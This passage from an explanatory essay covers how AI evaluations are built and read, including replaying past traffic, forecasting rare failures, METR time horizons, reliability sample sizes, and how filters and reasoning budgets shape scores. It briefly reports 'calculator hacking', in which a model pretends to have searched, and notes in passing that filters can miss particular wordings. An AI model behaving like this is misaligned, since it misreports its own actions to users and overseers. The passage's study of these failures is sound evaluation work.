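A developer with a new model can go further and test it on queries that people sent to the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They sampled messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and removed identifying details. They then gave the new model each conversation up to the sampled message, had it write the next reply, and used another model to check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.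 After release, they ran the same checks on real traffic to see how well the test had predicted the new model's misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. It reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or about 6.7. It also compared replay with tests on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13. Difficult prompts may be good for finding faults, but they are a poor way to estimate how often those faults occur.

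For GPT-5.4, replay did not do better overall than the simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The no-change forecast was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the average score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance didn't favour replay. Many rates had barely moved, which made the no-change forecast hard to beat. Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning.

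The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why forecasts went wrong, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. This made the query mix correct, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5.

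The query mix still matters, because successive versions of ChatGPT receive much the same queries. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations instead of recent traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With WildChat, they still identified the better of two models 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Outside researchers can therefore learn something from old public logs, but much less than the developer can learn from its own recent traffic.

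Replay is harder when a model acts instead of answering. A programming agent may run hundreds of commands, and the files they depend on will have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 sessions of its own employees, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent when the imitating model lacked that access. Replayed chats are also hard to distinguish from real ones, since GPT-5.2 classified about 5 per cent of each as tests.

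A company that uses somebody else's model can test a new model by replaying its own records. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the new model works through an old case and receives the tool outputs recorded the first time. The company can then compare the two models' conclusions across, say, 50 saved cases without touching a live system. This works as long as the new model makes roughly the same tool calls, since there is no recorded output for a command the old model didn't run. The cinema app has no tools, so its owner needs only a file of old comments and the correct label for each.

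### Rare queries

A product may serve a million queries a day, while most tests contain no more than a few thousand. If one query in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of that kind, yet the product will receive about 1,000 of them every day. Angell and colleagues point out that even if each of a million daily queries has only a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will give one harmful answer a day on average.

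Queries are not all equally risky, and the more a product serves, the worse its worst one is likely to be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a regular pattern in this growth. For each query they estimated the probability that the model's answer would show some unwanted behaviour. They then looked at how the highest probability in a set, which they call the worst-query risk, depended on the size of the set. If *p*(*n*) is the highest probability to expect among *n* queries, the pattern is approximately

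$$-\ln p(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

with *C* and *k* fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 test queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The logarithm on the left falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is three-quarters of its earlier value. If it keeps falling by a quarter with every tenfold increase, the forecast is:

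| Queries served | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 18 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 per cent of cases. That is a wide margin, but someone who looked only at the 900 queries might have seen no failure at all. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the riskiest in the test. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test.

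The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues made accurate forecasts under this assumption, which they met by randomly splitting 7,725 reworded requests into a test set and a simulated deployment. Real attackers change their queries when the old ones stop working, so both experiments provide little evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be for real attacks.

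With replay, developers don't have to guess the distribution of queries, but they can find only behaviour that appears in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer behaviour, developers still need to search deliberately, or to oversample risky queries and reweight the results.

### Drift after release

A test that matched the query mix in February may not match it in April. Anthropic's June report found that personal conversations rose from about 35 per cent of chat and Cowork use on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

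Anthropic's earlier reports each used data from a single week. *Learning curves*, the March report (Anthropic, 2026), covered 5 to 12 February, so it could not have captured the April surge. Slower changes matter too. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24 to 19 per cent of traffic in the three months to February 2026. A test that covered only those ten tasks would have represented a shrinking share of usage.

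As with the romantic comedies, how much drift changes a score depends on the gap in success rates between kinds of query. If a model handled 80 per cent of personal queries and 90 per cent of the rest, the move from weekday to weekend would lower its average by only about 1.5 points. An eightfold rise in tax queries may also barely affect the average, because they are rare. But assuming the model is no better at tax in April, about eight times as many people as usual would get a wrong answer about their tax, all in the same week.

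Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in ChatGPT than between successive models. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so drift in the queries may explain only part of the variation. The researchers had sampled queries from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but later thought that the most recent queries might have given better forecasts. For a product with a busy season, combining last month's queries with those from the same season last year may be a sensible compromise.

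Releasing a new model can itself change the mix of queries, because people bring harder work to a model that can do it. Logs of the old model's traffic don't contain the requests that users had given up making, so a test that replays every conversation from the past year would still miss them.

The cinema app's owner can track drift with fairly little work. Once a month she can sort a sample of new comments into kinds, without checking the model's answers, and reweight her old results to match the new mix. If she adds a form for reporting lost property, the app will start to receive a kind of comment that her test didn't contain, and she will have to label some of these comments and test the model again.

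## How much error does the claim permit?

Suppose Kevin's job is to date Ming vases rather than spot forgeries. He dates 90 out of every 100 vases to within 50 years of the true date, but only 40 to within 10 years. An insurer who needs a rough date can truthfully say that Kevin can date a Ming vase, but a historian who needs the right decade would have to say, based on the same answers, that he can't.

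An error tolerance specifies how good a single response must be and how often the model may miss that standard before the claim is false. The evaluator writes the standard into the success condition, and the permitted failure rate is the ε in the formulas for ability claims. Kevin fails 10 per cent of the time by the insurer's standard and 60 per cent by the historian's, so a failure rate means little until the evaluator has stated what counts as a failure.

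### Code that passes its tests but not a review

Programs are usually judged by automated tests, such as the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers who look after a software project expect more, because they have to work with the code afterwards. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured how far the two standards differ.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The models were GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each pull request, and they could either accept it or ask for changes. METR told them to judge as they normally would, except that a pull request didn't need to include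 tests.

Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

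The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, which covers wordy code and code that ignores the project's conventions. A more serious reason was that the patch broke something elsewhere in the project, and the most serious was that it did not properly solve the problem, even though it had passed the tests. Claude 4 Opus passed review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. By the maintainers' standards, GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Claude models.

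How many of these rejections matter depends on the claim. Someone who needs a script to run only once can ignore the project's conventions and count patches that were merely untidy as successes. But strictness about final details does not explain the whole gap. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which a patch met if the maintainers thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable. About 85 per cent of the human patches met it, but the models' scores were still only about half of their automated scores.

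METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, because each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR also thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that these models could write acceptable patches unaided at the rate their scores suggested, but much weaker evidence about what they could do after a round of comments.

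The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones (standard error 5.5), which might mean that the gap was growing. But when METR looked only at models that had led the field on release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is compatible with the gap growing, shrinking or staying the same.

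### Tests that reject good work

Faulty success conditions, like the tests that OpenAI criticised in SWE-bench Verified, can also make a model look worse than it is. METR's maintainers found fewer such faults. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and because a patch that fails an unfair test may still be wrong for other reasons.

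OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each flagged task in its original code, and a researcher made the final decisions, counting 200 tasks (27 per cent) as broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 (34 per cent) as broken.

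Most of the faults make good work fail. Some tests require one way of writing the code when the instructions allow several. Some instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce, and others point the model towards the wrong behaviour. But some tests check too little, so incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1 per cent.

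Models can pass some broken tasks. The leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and 80.3 per cent of its 731 tasks is about 587. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 75, or about a third, of the broken ones. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, or the tests may have checked too little.

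The two kinds of fault can offset each other in the score and still cause problems for anyone who relies on it. Suppose a model writes 100 patches, of which 60 are good, and the tests reject 6 of the good ones and accept 12 of the 40 bad ones. The score is 66, close to the true figure of 60, but if a company merged every patch that passed, 12 of those 66 patches, or 18 per cent, would be bad.

Much professional work has no automated tests, so somebody has to decide whether a result is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

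METR has started to add such tasks to its evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the new tasks, in which models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. None was good enough to use, but the best, from Claude Opus 5.5, was graded "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". If METR had recorded only whether each design was usable, it would have recorded zero both times and missed the improvement.

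### Time horizons

After deciding what counts as success, an evaluator must still choose how much failure to allow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the organization's best-known measure, a model's 50% time horizon, as the length of task at which the model is expected to fail half the time. Task length is how long a human expert needs, not how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

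To estimate the horizon, METR runs the model several times on each of its tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human expert needs, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. To find the horizon for any other success rate *p*, one sets the curve equal to *p* and solves for *t*:

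$$p\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter. A model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if β is 1, and about 12 minutes if β is 0.6.

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
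| 90% | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 73 seconds | 3 seconds |

So two models with the same headline figure can differ greatly in the work a cautious user could give them. Real models differ in this way too. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 but an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that, on an earlier set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.8.

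The newest figures are far higher. Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50% horizon and β is still about 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about four hours. If both horizons keep doubling at that pace, models would take about a year to go from completing half of week-long tasks to completing 80% of them.

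### How firm are the numbers?

Estimates of long time horizons rest on few tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of its task suite introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. The November update includes longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are again estimates.

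Counting some of a model's failures as successes can also lower its estimated 50% horizon. When an analyst at METR did this for Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The fitted curve must approach 100% success on very short tasks, so a few careless mistakes on them make the best-fitting curve much shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, and there are too few of those to correct it.

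The same analyst tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100 per cent. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised those few.

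Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for them. Outside this range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a small change in a model's success rate on these short tasks could move its 80% horizon from 2 minutes to 30, or the reverse.

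The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The choice of tasks affects it more. When METR revised its suite, the doubling time for models from 2023 onwards fell from 165 to 131 days. Even so, time horizons are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of the length of task a particular model can do.

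### Shorter horizons in real use

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score, but most jobs have neither. METR reports that models do worse on messier tasks and that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A stricter standard for counting a response as a success therefore shortens the time horizon, even if the model and the tasks stay the same.

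Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of models. At an 80 per cent success rate, the real tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI (after an adjustment) and 9 minutes at Google. Naam's estimates from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

These ratios do not measure how much benchmarks exaggerate in general. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from an overall index of the models' scores instead of using METR's own measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways. He also lists an objection he received that some tasks may be impossible, either because no one could do them or because employees forgot to include necessary information.

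Impossible requests can greatly shorten a model's 80% horizon. If 15 per cent of real requests at every length are impossible, a model has to succeed on 80/85, or about 94 per cent, of the possible ones to succeed on 80 per cent of all requests. For the model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.6, METR's formula then gives an 80% horizon of just over one minute instead of 12, although the model's ability hasn't changed. Its 50% horizon falls proportionally less, from 120 minutes to about 66. If a fifth or more of the requests were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon at all.

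An employer assessing a deployment-specific claim would be right to count every failure, whatever its cause, because impossible requests are part of the deployment's query mix. Someone comparing the models' abilities would want to leave those requests out.

### Half of the tasks, or half of the time?

A 50 per cent success rate, like a benchmark score, may come from a model that always succeeds on the same half of the tasks or from one that has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding on each task. Running each task only once would not show which.

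Running each task three times can. The model that always succeeds on half of the tasks gets all three tries right on 50 per cent of them. The coin-tossing model does so on only 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. If one success in three tries is enough, the order reverses, because the coin-tossing model fails all three times on just 12.5 per cent of tasks and so succeeds at least once on 87.5 per cent. Evaluators often call the two measures pass^k and pass@k. With *p* as the model's chance of success on a given task, and the average taken over tasks, they are

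$$\text{all of } k = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p^k\,] \qquad\qquad \text{any of } k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[\,(1-p)^k\,]$$

Real models fall between the extremes. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The last row of this table assumes that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the tasks with mixed results.

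| Model | Average | All of three tries | Any of three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds half of the time on every task | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Thirds, as with GPT-5 | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

"Every time" here means only a few runs, since METR usually runs each task six or eight times. A model with a 90 per cent chance of success on a task would succeed in all of six runs more than half of the time. GPT-5 may therefore occasionally fail some of the tasks it seemed to have mastered if a product sent it thousands of similar requests.

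Whether a model's failures are consistent or random affects what a user can do about them. If the model always fails on the same tasks, she can learn which ones they are and give them to somebody else, but running the model again wastes money. If it fails at random, she can't predict which tasks will go wrong, but another attempt will often work. She benefits from the extra attempts only if she can tell which one succeeded. A programmer with good tests can ask for three patches and keep the one that passes, but a customer who receives three different answers about a refund is worse off than if he had received only one.

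### How many trials does 99 per cent need?

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants a model to answer questions about refunds and will accept no more than one wrong answer in 100. She tests it on 50 questions from her customers and it gets them all right. This is only limited evidence that the model meets her standard, because a model that gets five in 100 wrong would still have a chance of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, of answering all 50 correctly.

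To support a claim of 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, she needs a run of successes so long that a model with exactly 99 per cent reliability would manage it less than 5 per cent of the time. The number of trials *n* must satisfy

$$0.99^n \leq 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

That means 299 trials without a single failure. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the error rate she is willing to accept.

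| Reliability claimed | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If the model makes one mistake, she needs 473 trials instead of 299. The test is also hard to pass. A model with a true reliability of 99 per cent will nearly always make at least one mistake in 299 trials, and even one with 99.9 per cent reliability has only a 74 per cent chance of making none. A single failure therefore justifies further testing but doesn't prove that the model misses her standard.

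The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the product's own mix of queries, so asking 30 questions ten times each would not meet its assumptions.

These numbers help explain why METR publishes no 99% time horizon. Even if a model succeeded on all 228 tasks in the suite, and the tasks were all the same length, this would support a reliability of only about 98.7 per cent. The tasks actually range from a second to more than 20 hours. METR says it would need many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Broken tasks would also heavily affect the result. If faulty tests made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99 per cent. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50 and 80 per cent, but this is an extrapolation.

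### When a low success rate is enough

Half may be enough for Curry's difficult three-pointers, but nobody would say that a pharmacist who is right half of the time can fill prescriptions. Part of the difference is what a failure costs. Suppose each success is worth *b* to the user, and each failure costs *c*, including the trouble of noticing and correcting it. With an error rate of ε, the model is worth using on average if its successes are worth more than its failures cost:

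$$(1-\varepsilon)\,b > \varepsilon\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

If each correct answer about a refund saves the shop £4 and each wrong one costs £76, the shop loses money when the model is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. For a mathematician with a program that checks proofs, a correct proof might be worth £10,000 and a failed attempt might cost £1 in computing time, so she could tolerate about 9,999 failures in 10,000 attempts. The same 10 per cent error rate would be too high for the shop but far below the mathematician's limit.

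The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative and a higher one "mere icing on the cake". It concludes that a small rise in a benchmark score may correspond to a huge gain in real capability, or to almost none. A rise from 0 to 2 per cent would transform the mathematician's work, but the shop would notice no difference until the score passed 95 per cent.

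Many harmful abilities resemble proof-finding more than customer service. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of writing a working attack on a computer system. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, and he can run each attempt to see whether it works. He loses little when an attempt fails, and a successful attack harms other people. A government that applied the shop's standard would wrongly conclude that the model can't write such attacks.

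A 5 per cent success rate is less worrying if the attacker can't easily check the results. Someone who asks for a way to make a poison and gets one correct method among 20 would have to test them in a laboratory, which is expensive and dangerous. Repeated attempts on the same target also add nothing if the 5 per cent is an average over targets, with certain success against one in 20 and certain failure against the others. Evaluators of harmful abilities therefore need to report any-of-*k* results for each target separately, and say how an attacker could recognise a success.

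Showing that a model lacks a harmful ability is correspondingly difficult. By the same arithmetic as for the shop, 299 failures in 299 attempts support the claim that the model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time under the conditions tested. But at a rate of exactly 1 per cent, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Evaluators also run out of tasks that are hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model previously tested by METR had solved, so METR could not get a bound from the results. Using these results, earlier trends and information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That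 judgement would be correct even if the model could complete one such project in ten, and a laboratory that could run ten copies and recognise a good result might find such a model very useful.

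## Which conditions does the developer fix, and which can the user change?

A deployment-specific claim has to state the background conditions as well as the queries and the permitted error. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends that descriptions of what a model can do also name its tools, sampling settings and whatever else surrounds the network. In some products that includes retrieval, which searches for documents and adds them to the model's input. It also helps to know who can change each part, because that determines which conditions a claim may treat as constant.

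### Who controls each condition

People reach models in four main ways. A chat product is a website or app such as ChatGPT. A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to the model. In a fixed-menu service, users choose from a set list of questions, and a hidden prompt turns their choice into the model's input. Harding and Sharadin give online customer service as an example. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download.

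| Condition | Chat product | Programming interface | Fixed-menu service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Developer | Developer | Developer | Whoever runs the model |
| Sampling settings | Developer | Customer, within limits | Company offering the service | Whoever runs the model |
| System prompt | Developer | Customer, though others may add text | Company | Whoever runs the model |
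| Tools | Developer; user can switch some off | Mostly the customer | Company | Whoever runs the model |
| Reasoning budget | Developer sets a default; user may change it | Customer, up to a cap | Company | Whoever runs the model |
| Retrieval | Developer; user can add files | Customer | Company | Whoever runs the model |
| Filters | Developer | Developer; customer can add more | Developer and company | Whoever runs the model |
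| Model version | Developer; user may pick from a list | Customer, until the developer withdraws it | Company | Whoever runs the model |

These arrangements are typical, but there are plenty of exceptions. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the developer of the Kimi models explains that it traced many odd benchmark scores to customers' sampling settings, so its own API now enforces one pair of settings whenever the model reasons before answering. *Forty Questions*, a study of which models different APIs serve, found that some requests sent through the reseller OpenRouter reached the model with context the caller had not sent.

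Most people who use an open-weight model also control less than the last column lists. They rent the model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves, and the company makes most of the choices in that column.

The owner of the cinema app, an API customer, controls the instruction around each comment and the one-word limit, while her users control only their comments. The developer can still change the filters and the serving software without asking her.

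### The fixed-point rule

Harding and Sharadin treat everything in the table except the model version as a background condition. They base this on the rule of thumb they call the fixed-point perspective, under which a way of drawing the model's boundary is principled if and only if it picks out what stays the same across all evaluations of the model.

Suppose everyone who tests a chatbot uses its website. Nobody varies its system prompt, so under the rule the system prompt is part of the model. The developer then opens an API, customers start writing their own system prompts, and the original one becomes a background condition, although the network hasn't changed. Harding and Sharadin can accept this, since they regard the boundary as largely a convention. But two evaluators who can vary different things may mean different objects by "the model", so each has to list what stayed constant in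 her tests.

Harding and Sharadin also leave hardware out of a model's identity, because people rarely make claims about what GPT-4 can do on particular chips. That was reasonable in 2024. Evaluators have since started comparing companies that serve the same network, and have found that the serving software and hardware can change a score by more than ten points. By the fixed-point rule, both now belong with the background conditions too.

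### The best prompt and the usual prompt

In most deployments, the user's main freedom is the wording of the prompt. A claim about misuse and a claim about usefulness treat that freedom differently. Let *s*(*p*) be the success rate with prompt *p*, *R* the set of prompts within a user's reach, and *P* how often users actually write each prompt. The two claims then concern

$$\text{misuse:}\;\; \max_{p \in R}\, s(p) \qquad\qquad \text{usefulness:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\,[\,s(p)\,]$$

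Suppose a company sells a tool that turns suppliers' invoices into spreadsheet rows. Of its users, 70 per cent type a short request that works half of the time, 25 per cent write a longer one that works 80 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent paste in a template that works 96 per cent of the time. The average success rate across all users is about 60 per cent. Advertising the tool as "96 per cent accurate" would be misleading, because only the users who paste in the template get that accuracy.

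The company can close most of this gap without changing the network by putting the template into the system prompt. The developer then sets the wording instead of the user.

For misuse, the set *R* is smallest for the fixed-menu service and otherwise grows from left to right across the table. Someone using a chat product can vary little besides the prompt. An API customer can also change the system prompt and the sampling settings, and someone with the weights can remove the filters and train the network further. Harding and Sharadin count a further-trained network as a new model, so strictly speaking a claim about the released model doesn't cover it. A government deciding whether a release is safe should still consider further-trained versions, since anyone who downloads the weights can make them.

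Defaults matter most for claims about usefulness, because people seldom change them. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming tool, Claude Code, from high to medium to cut long waits. Users could raise it again with one command. After users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, Anthropic added notices and a selector to remind them of the choice. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, most users still kept the medium setting. Until Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, a score measured at high effort would have described performance that was available to every user but that most did not get.

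### Filters

Unlike a good prompt, a filter prevents the user from accessing an ability. In Harding and Sharadin's example of a perfect filter, the network still has the ability, but the filter masks it, so the deployed system lacks it.

Real filters are imperfect, so the product keeps a small ability to produce what they are meant to block. Suppose a network writes working malware in response to 60 per cent of requests. If the filter misses 1 per cent of the malware at random, each request succeeds 0.6 per cent of the time, and an attacker who makes 300 requests has an 84 per cent chance of at least one success. But a filter's misses usually aren't random. If it always misses one particular wording and catches the rest, an attacker who uses that wording succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and other attackers never succeed. The average success rate over prompts may be the same in both cases.

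Developers have reason to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose a developer gives a model the same 200 harmful requests twice, and gets 90 usable answers with the filters off and 2 with them on. The first result is evidence that the network can give this kind of help. The second supports a narrower claim, that the product rarely gives it to people who ask in these ways. The second result doesn't show how much a determined person could get with other wordings, and it no longer applies once the developer changes the filter.

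A poor result on a test of harmful abilities is more reassuring with the filters off than with them on. Filters only remove answers, so a product can't give harmful help that its network can't produce. This holds only if the test includes the product's tools, since a search engine or a program that runs code could supply what the network lacks. For an open-weight release, the result with the filters on is irrelevant, because the filters don't come with the download.

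Developers also train models to refuse, and this safeguard remains when the filters are off. Lin points out that the training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, so nobody can simply switch it off. A low score with the filters off may reflect refusals rather than inability. To find out which, a developer can test a version that never had the refusal training. On Harding and Sharadin's account, that version is a different but closely related model, and its success is good evidence of what the released model would do if somebody undid the training.

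### Reasoning budgets

Many recent models reason at length in writing before they answer, and whoever serves the model decides how much it can write. Harding and Sharadin observe that asking a model to reason step by step doesn't affect whether it attempts a task, only how likely an attempt is to succeed. A limit that is too low can affect either one, because the model may run out of room before it answers, or it may reason badly.

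Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, compared hosted versions of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that several companies host. It ran the official weights on its own machines as a reference, then sent the same tests to each host's endpoint, the address customers use to reach the model. Some hosts capped output length so tightly that responses stopped before the model finished reasoning. On 250 hard science questions, the most restrictive endpoints got at most half the reference score.

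In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 80.0 per cent on the AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition for school pupils, when run on Microsoft's Azure in August 2025. On six other hosts it scored 93.3 per cent, equivalent to four more correct answers. The testers had requested high reasoning effort, but Azure's old serving software ignored the request and always used medium effort. After Microsoft updated the software, the model scored 93.3 per cent on Azure too.

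Extra reasoning doesn't always help much. Wang and colleagues mainly compared chat products with APIs, but they also varied the reasoning budget of four models on two sets of short multiple-choice questions. Only one of the eight comparisons showed a significant effect, of about 2 points. The budget probably also matters little for very small tasks, such as a five-word comment about a cinema seat.

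### Scaffolds

When a model acts as an agent, a program called a scaffold (or harness) gives it tools, controls its access to its earlier work, and determines when it stops. Estimates of the scaffold's effect on scores range from almost nothing to half of the scale.

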